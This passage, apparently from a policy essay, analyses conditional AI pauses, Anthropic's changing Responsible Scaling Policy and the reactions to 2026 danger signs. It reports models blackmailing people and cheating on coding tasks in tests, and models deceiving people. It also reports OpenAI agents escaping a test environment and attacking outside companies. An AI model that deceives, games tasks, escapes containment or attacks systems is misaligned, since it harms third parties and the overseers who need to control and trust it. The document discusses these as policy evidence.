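Suppose the two sides are negotiating over how to divide 100 points, and each expects to get 60 next year, once the evidence has changed the other's mind. If a year's delay loses 10% of the value, each side thinks waiting is worth 54 points and will refuse any less today, so they can't make a deal. If the delay loses 20%, each will accept 48, and they can.

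Delay is worse for the side that favors caution, because AI development continues while the two sides talk. That gives the cautious side more reason to settle early, which the other side can use to get a weaker trigger. Waiting can also destroy the bargain, because the two sides have to make it before they know the results.

A conditional rule removes part of the reason to wait, because a party that expects reassuring evidence can write that expectation into the terms. But the parties still have to agree on a threshold and a starting rule, and each may put that off in the hope that the other will give in.

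### Can any evidence refute a prediction of doom?

A party can accept a test in principle and still hold a view that no result would change. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book calls for a global ban. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, an AI start-up. According to the essay, critics accuse the company of helping to destroy the world.

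Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems strange goals, and that powerful enough systems will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory is untestable in practice if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They argue that if we dismiss friendly behavior because the AI might be pretending, we could also suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies of trying to poison the office.

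They also examine the book's evidence of "alien drives", which includes models that blackmailed people in tests and cheated on coding tasks. They think these faults look distinctly human.

If the complaint is correct, it is a serious problem for a conditional pause. For someone whose theory predicts the same test results whether AI is dangerous or safe, those results have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a test that finds no danger signs could not persuade them to let development continue.

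Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers get only one try, because safety methods that work on a weak AI may fail on one that could kill everyone, and nobody could learn from that failure. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between these two kinds of AI is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to shut off like a simple tool but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

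The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. His essay is titled *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026). If that is right, the lack of a decisive test comes from the danger itself and isn't a fault in the theory. But the same problem also counts against letting developers go ahead until the evidence is clear.

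Other defenders of the pessimists say that a prediction can only be tested against a rival prediction, and that people who warned early about powerful AI were right against those who thought it was impossible in their lifetimes. This is a fair point, but a danger sign has to distinguish the pessimists' view from that of optimists who also expected powerful AI but thought it would be harmless. Most of the early predictions don't do this.

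The complaint also doesn't apply to everyone who is worried. The concerned participants in 2023 said they would be less worried if METR and similar groups had not found dangerous self-copying abilities by 2030.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* criticizes the probabilities people assign to AI catastrophe. It contrasts them with John Graunt's 1662 calculation from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. Anyone could check Graunt's figure, whereas there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the risk. But people can still check forecasts about what AI will do by 2030, and a trigger depends on those forecasts.

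### Have the danger signs already appeared?

Some people who want a pause, by contrast, suggest that a conditional rule written in 2020 would have required one if AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. These people argue that developers should act as if they had promised to follow such a rule, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are necessary and the developers have put them in place. They think the rule should apply to any system that looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't clearly passed the threshold.

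One reply is that nobody made this promise. If people choose the signs afterward, they can pick the ones that appeared and forget the ones that didn't. If both sides had negotiated a rule in 2020, they might have set a higher threshold.

Another reply is that the signs turned out to be weaker evidence than people expected. Suppose someone in 2020 thought deception would appear in 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. After seeing many apparently harmless models deceive people in artificial tests, they might raise their figure for safe systems to 60%. Seeing deception in a new system would then raise their estimate that it is dangerous from 5% to only 6.6%, instead of 30%.

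Calling a danger sign a false alarm after it appears can be an honest correction, but a skeptic could do it every time. A skeptic whose only reason is that AI is safe is assuming the conclusion. The skeptic should have an independent reason, such as a long record of models that showed the sign and then caused no serious harm. Even that record is weak evidence about much more capable models.

Both sides can explain away evidence against their views. Pessimists can dismiss good behavior as pretense, and optimists can dismiss bad behavior as a quirk of the test. Writing down the trigger beforehand makes this harder, especially if each party also records how much its estimate of the risk would change if the sign appeared and if it didn't. A party whose estimate wouldn't change in either case would then have to admit that before anyone signed.

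The parties will sometimes learn that a test is worse than they thought, so they need a way to change it. They could allow changes to the hit rate or the threshold only before the next round of testing, so that neither side can change them to avoid a result it dislikes.

Even with a written trigger, the parties may still disagree about whether a borderline result meets it, and the trigger can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw. Writing it down also doesn't make a company willing to act. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) observes that promises to pause that depend on what rivals do require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do. The same reluctance would be a problem when the ambiguous evidence comes from a safety test.

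### A change of mind in November 2026

People do sometimes change their minds. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

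Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the Olympiad, and in 2026 they took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two years before the essay, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so much didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Models have since done this in mathematics.

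Patel also cites METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and notes that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth to more than $7,000 worth over the summer.

The argument depends on AI research being like mathematics, with many well-defined problems and clear ways to check the answers. Critics doubted this. Cindy Wu, for one, objected that most of the work of building general AI is finding good measures of progress. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by suggesting several measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also accepted that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do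 the job of Patel's video editor.

Two weeks after the essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Mechanize essay who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Although they had seen much of the same evidence, Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to expect AI to keep accelerating its own development without more computing power or data. His median date for full automation was 2040, and he thought it was too early to pause.

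Patel changed his mind about how soon powerful AI will arrive, which is a different question from how dangerous it will be. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice.

Evidence about speed could even widen this kind of disagreement. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Another puts these chances at 50% and 70%. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence arriving by 2029 are then 2% and 35%. If it did arrive by then, they would agree that it had, but their estimates would rise to 10% and 70%. With a break-even risk of 20%, the first person would still want to go ahead.

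## Do promises to pause hold once the threshold is reached?

Even people who agree that a danger sign has appeared may not do what they promised. Anthropic has the longest record with such promises. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish if-then commitments, which it called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has since rewritten the policy twice and amended it six times.

### What Anthropic promised

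Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The models of 2023 needed only ASL-2 protection against misuse and theft. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need the stricter ASL-3. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic promised the public that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection. If the next set of safeguards wasn't ready in time, the company would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, quotes the company's own account of the policy.

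The promise had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it considerably. From then on, the promise had a reciprocity condition, set out in a footnote, that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

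The triggers changed as well. In 2023 Anthropic would have had to apply stricter safeguards to an AI that could copy itself and survive without human help, much as in the anonymous researcher's proposal. A year later the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer require them automatically, because it no longer thought the original level dangerous enough to justify ASL-3. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between a tested model and the threshold, since its researchers couldn't measure the margin with confidence. These changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic could make them without any outside party's agreement.

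### The thresholds that came due

The first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards in place because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) later called the cost to the company reasonable. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has not lowered these safeguards since.

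In the same month, however, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, so a few dishonest employees would add little risk. That is plausible, but relaxing a standard in the month the company had to meet it will invite suspicion.

The next threshold was an AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy,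 which no longer contained this threshold.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes the promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 protection is in the first group. The second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone, includes security strong enough to stop thieves working for a foreign government.

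Anthropic replaced it with Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that the company says are not "hard commitments". The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous too, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

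The only remaining promises to delay are in an appendix and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or loses its lead |
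| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A single rival can release Anthropic from both promises to delay if that rival is careless and close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe.

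Williams and Freund point out that the default has also reversed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the rule no longer requires it to keep strong safeguards in that case.

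Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, lists version 3.4, from July, as current.

### Was a promise broken?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organization, says the top security standard it defines is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

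Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protection, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Ambiguous tests were only part of the explanation. When the company was unsure, it had installed the safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped to use its findings to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the findings were too weak for that.

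Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One recalled hearing from employees on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. They also argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

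Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, replied that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had wanted such policies to push companies to build safeguards, to test rules that governments might adopt, and to create a shared understanding of the risks. In his 2024 primer, he had suggested an escape clause in case a less careful developer was about to take the lead.

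He also argued that the old policy gave the company bad incentives. He saw no realistic way to reach the higher security levels in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. Because declaring a threshold crossed would have hurt the company so much, people there had a reason to conclude that it hadn't been. He thought a unilateral pause on this scale would be a mistake.

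The footnote supports Karnofsky, but Anthropic's description of the policy supports the critics. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. They criticized the new version at first but came to prefer it, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and thought it better for the company to be honest about that.

Honesty is an improvement, but it came late for people who tolerated fast development from 2023 to 2026 because they relied on the promise to pause at the threshold, and who can't take back that concession.

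### November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached the threshold for automating AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold can be met if the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

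Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If the effective scale of training, which combines computing power and efficiency, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that time. A July amendment excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering. In one version, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next, on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said this model had probably not met it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on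 the company's news or policy pages.

The policy then calls for ambitious security research, tests of how Claude behaves, reports with outside review, and complete records of AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. It also calls for an internal team that is better than outside bug hunters at finding ways around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed in October. The policy doesn't call for a pause unless one of the situations in the appendix applies.

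Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding could have had very different consequences. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 took its research threshold from the highest threshold in the old policy. People at Anthropic generally understood that older threshold to require security against foreign governments. Karnofsky thought the company could achieve this in time only by pausing or doing something close to it. The definition has since changed, and Anthropic might have used the escape clause, but it would at least have had to explain why.

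On November 30 the company slowed down anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* adds that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

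The policy didn't require any of these steps, so dropping the promise to pause didn't prevent the company from acting cautiously. But the steps are small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would add up to 84 days.

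In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the wait, Amodei (2026) still describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also a conditional promise, but he specifies no danger sign or threshold, and only the company would judge whether the condition had been met.

### Other companies and the law

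Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026. The frameworks differ on whether a company must stop development. Meta, for example, promises in its framework to halt development while it investigates a possible catastrophic scenario. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports it introduced.

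Some governments have built laws on these frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely let them decide what it contains. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. This is close to a duty to stop, although the company is the first to judge what is acceptable.

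Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, so these laws didn't prevent it from rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Why a company may not stop alone

In the earlier examples, the alternative to going ahead was a pause that everyone observes. If one company stops alone, its rivals continue, so most of the danger remains and the company loses customers and influence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI.

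Suppose that one company pausing alone removes a tenth of the danger, and that the company counts its own losses as 10 points. Safe progress is still worth 100 points, a joint pause 80 and a catastrophe 0. After the danger sign appears, the skeptic puts the risk at about 30% and the worried party puts it at about 84%.

| Estimated risk | Go ahead | Everyone pauses | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
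| 30% | 70 | **80** | 63 |
| 84% | 16 | **80** | 14.4 |

In both rows, the evidence is strong enough that the company would rather have everyone pause than go ahead, but it would still rather go ahead than pause alone. A stronger danger sign wouldn't give it a reason to pause alone, since even a company certain of catastrophe would gain only 10 points from doing so and still lose 10.

The result changes if the company is far ahead. If its pause removed half the danger, the company would pause alone at any risk above 20%. The first row of Anthropic's appendix covers roughly this case.

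A lone pause might also persuade others to stop. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and could have led to wider action. If the risk is 30%, the company needs at least a 41% chance that everyone else will join before it stops. If the risk is 84%, a chance of about 2.4% is enough, because going ahead is so bad.

Anthropic would reply that stopping alone could increase the danger by leaving the field to careless rivals. If stopping alone raised the risk from 84% to 90%, the company would need a 20% chance that the others would join to justify stopping. So this argument justifies continuing only if a very worried company is fairly sure that its rivals wouldn't follow its example.

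Both sides accepted the rule because it tied a pause to evidence of danger. The original bargain said little about whether other developers would also have to pause, and Anthropic found that it wouldn't act on the evidence unless they did. A party that favors caution should therefore ask for a written statement of both what evidence would trigger a pause and whether the pause depends on other developers pausing too.

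### What could make the promise hold?

A law that stops every developer at the same threshold would replace the last column of the table with the one before it. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law while refusing to do alone what the law would require. One possible test of its sincerity is how hard it pushes for that law. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for strong regulation than it had by early 2026.

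Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. Parekh reports that the law would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a wait the company will accept if its rivals must do the same.

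Penalties can make going ahead less attractive. In the first row of the table, the company prefers going ahead to stopping alone by 7 points, so it would stop if it expected to lose more than that in fines. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be worth more than 14 points. Fining companies for breaking their own published policies gives them a reason to promise less, but fining them for passing a threshold set in law does not.

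Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against the worst outcomes, since nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, but that liability isn't enough without regulation. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas.

Outside verification would help companies get the "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals that the appendix demands, which they can't easily get by themselves. Reviewers with access to several companies could tell each one whether the others were meeting the same standard, but they need to be able to publish what they find. When Anthropic redacts a review, METR may at least disclose the redaction and whether the missing material was important to METR's conclusions. Zinner notes that readers still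 can't check the forecasts behind the November decision.

If every company adopted the second promise in Anthropic's appendix, each could wait for the others to make their models safe first, and all of them could continue indefinitely without breaking their word. A pledge that takes effect only once all the leading developers have signed avoids this problem, because signing early does not put a company at a disadvantage.

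The bills before Congress in 2026 address different parts of the problem. Senator Jerry Moran's bill concerns the capability to shut AI systems down. That capability would make a pause easier to carry out but wouldn't oblige anyone to pause. Representative Greg Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would bind all American developers at once, so none would have to stop alone. The ban has no danger sign apart from the banned activity itself, so people who expect great benefits from automated research have much more to lose than under a conditional rule.

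Neither proposal was law in early December. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a broader ban on superintelligence in September. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar considered the narrower ban a priority for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

American law can't bind developers in China. Amodei supports three further bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) to hold China back. If they worked, an American pause could last longer before Chinese companies caught up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the pause would be long enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China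 seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

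## Did the danger signs of 2026 bring the two sides together?

Between June and December 2026, AI companies reported two kinds of danger sign that people had proposed as triggers for a pause. AI was doing much more of the work of AI research, and AI systems had attacked organizations that nobody had asked them to attack. The two sides had not agreed on a rule beforehand, so these months can't show whether a conditional pause would work, only how people with different views reacted to the evidence. If such evidence can bring the sides together, some people who had opposed slowing down should have changed their minds, and the sides should have come closer to naming a trigger.

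### Anthropic's report in June

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4. The company measured how much faster its staff worked. It also tested whether Claude could decide what to do next, because people were still better at choosing the direction of research.

Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments in which a colleague had chosen a poor next step while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. They showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64%. Using only moments when a person had chosen badly favors the models. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only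 about 20% of the time.

Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, which it thought unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which it thought the evidence pointed to, AI does most of the work while people still set the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. The occasional faults of today's models might then become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. But Anthropic also thought such systems might solve the safety problem or be wise enough to stop. Its evidence therefore showed that AI research was speeding up, but not how dangerous the result would be.

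Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI. A pause would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The company noted that governments had taken decades to build such checks for nuclear missiles. It promised research and meetings on the subject, and left the conditions for starting and ending a pause to those discussions.

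### OpenAI's disclosure in July

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, chief executive Sam Altman soon said on a podcast that OpenAI had halted at least part of its work to deal with the problem.

This was close to a conditional pause in practice. OpenAI stopped because of evidence about its own models, without waiting for its rivals to stop. But OpenAI itself decided how much to halt and for how long.

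The attack changed some opinions. Mowshowitz had opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor and it seemed too early, except when a company could not pass required safety tests. Mowshowitz thought such a company should pause its most advanced training until it could pass. After the attack, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might already be in that position, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they were too.

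In September, Amodei wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Both were already worried about AI, so their reactions say little about whether the attack would persuade a skeptic.

### What the employees requested

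On July 28, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of three short paragraphs and a request. It says AI could create a much better future, but warns that automated research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. It adds that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

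The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not say what evidence would justify using the tools, how much developers would then have to slow down, who would decide, or what would allow developers to speed up again.

Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day. He thought the omissions were deliberate and wise. People who wanted to prepare could sign even if they thought it was too early to act. The word "pace" also avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown", and signers didn't have to endorse a particular view of the risk of extinction.

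The signatories included Amodei, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", which did not commit the company to doing anything now.

Andrew Trask calculated from LinkedIn staff numbers that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the statement by the evening of July 28. Many who didn't sign may never have seen it, so a missing signature isn't evidence of opposition. Senior people were more likely to sign. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

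### Why they signed

A copy of the signatory list from July 28 has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 public comments. People who comment probably hold stronger views than people who only sign, but the comments show a wide range of reasons for signing.

| Main reason | Signatories | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| To slow down soon | Leo Gao and David Clyde (OpenAI), Luke Bennett (Anthropic) | Companies must coordinate to slow the race. Clyde fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. |
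| To be ready for an emergency | Micah Carroll (OpenAI) | The world may soon want a slowdown or an indefinite ban, and can't build the necessary trust at short notice. |
| To have the option, although the pace is not yet dangerous | Jeremy Hadfield (Anthropic) | Automated research could make the pace dangerous over the next couple of years. |
| To avoid a badly designed pause | Danny Sawyer (Google), Dawn Song (Meta), Luke Drago (Thinking Machines) | A pause that people improvise in a crisis could do more harm than good, or put AI in too few hands. |
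| To have the option without losing the lead | Dylan Moore (OpenAI) | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while its competitors continue. |

Bennett wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Sawyer expected slowing down to be extremely difficult and signed mainly so that any attempt would follow careful research. The two might well oppose each other if a government proposed a slowdown.

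Vie McCoy of OpenAI, some of whose followers want AI as fast as possible, also signed. McCoy opposes stopping and promised those followers to fight both an endless pause and a bureaucracy that sets impossible requirements. Someone with this view needs a clear restart condition before agreeing to a pause, and the statement doesn't include one.

Some signatories meant different things by slowing down. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that it should mean shifting effort toward safety, not doing less research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international work partly to find out what "pace" should mean.

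Few of the comments mention the OpenAI incident, though Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". Many more people wrote about competition and the speed of progress, often from their own experience. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had tested AI capabilities for three years, was still shocked by the recent pace. The employees had probably begun organizing the statement before OpenAI's disclosure, since more than a thousand people signed it within a week. The signatures therefore can't all be treated as a response to the attack.

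Song came closest to discussing a trigger. She said any decision to slow down should be based on rigorous measurements of risk and broad international agreement, and she warned against arbitrary thresholds. This standard is sensible, but applied strictly, it could delay a pause until the evidence was very strong.

### An option without a trigger

The original numerical example helps explain why such different people could sign. Suppose nobody can arrange a pause without the tools. With them, the parties can adopt the conditional rule. For the party at 5%, that rule is worth 1.3 points more than going ahead, and for the party at 40% it is worth 24.4 points more. The party at 70% would rather pause immediately, but it needs the tools for that too. All three should want someone to build the tools, as long as building them costs little.

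Their agreement is therefore not just the product of opposite predictions, because the tools are useful at any of these estimates. But the party at 5% has a reason for concern. Once the tools exist, others could use them to impose an immediate pause, which this party values at only 80. If it thinks the chance of that is above about 8%, it is better off without the tools:

92% × 96.3 + 8% × 80 = 95,

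which is the value of simply going ahead. A written trigger could reassure this party, but might drive away signatories who wanted a different one. By leaving the trigger out, the employees gained signatures and left the optimists to trust that nobody would misuse the tools.

### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was glad the statement existed but thought its wording hid how serious the disagreement was. Mowshowitz reproduces Soares's clause-by-clause criticism and replies to it.

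Soares criticized the statement's opening sentence, which says that a better future is possible but "not guaranteed". In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or an over 90% chance of destroying civilization, and if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thought the opening sentence played down the danger more than any other in the statement.

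Soares also argued that the public will take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems that break out of tests and hack companies, while many signatories are thinking of systems that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that this was the right choice.

They also disagreed about the references to security measures and oversight. Soares thought the references made the problem look manageable by ordinary methods, when no human security measure would hold back a superintelligence that kept improving itself. Mowshowitz thought such measures would help a little. People can first agree that the measures are necessary and argue later about whether they are enough.

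Soares suggested saying that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version but thought far fewer people would have signed the statement if it had included the word "stop".

Mowshowitz has a good case if the aim was to get officials to start work. One reader of his post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that policymakers know they lack expertise, so public statements by credible people help them justify acting. Another reader doubted that a letter would change American policy, and compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence.

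But Soares identified a disagreement that the parties can't avoid when they write a trigger. With the test from the original example, a danger sign would raise a 2% estimate only to about 14%, and a clean result would lower a 90% estimate only to about 67%. If both parties had a break-even risk of 20%, neither result would change either party's decision. People with very low and very high estimates could sign the same request because its wording was ambiguous, but they would need a far better test to accept the same rule.

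### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further than the employees' statement. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, but he now wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration of AI research since roughly the summer. He clearly changed his policy after danger signs appeared, although he had warned about AI for years and still opposed a pause.

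He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives *embedded evaluators*, outside experts such as METR's staff, continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

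The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Embedded evaluators could help with two problems that make conditional rules fail. They could notice a danger sign earlier than outsiders who see only the finished model. In the example, the party at 40% prefers the rule to an immediate pause only if fewer than about 17% of warnings come too late, so earlier discovery could determine whether that party accepts the rule. Evaluators could also tell one company whether another had slowed down. But they can't require a company to act on what they find, and the three steps don't define any finding that would require it to act.

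By the end of November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

### People who drew other conclusions

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Because Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, Karpf took Amodei's warning as a reason to give him less power. The two disagree mainly about who should judge, and stronger evidence of danger would not settle that.

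Mowshowitz describes critics who dismissed the employees' statement as delusional or profit-driven, and others who saw any international agreement on AI as a step toward tyranny. In late November, some people who doubted that AI would keep speeding up its own development, such as Ege Erdil, still opposed a pause.

Some people who already feared AI concluded that slowing down was not enough. Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After Amodei's November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

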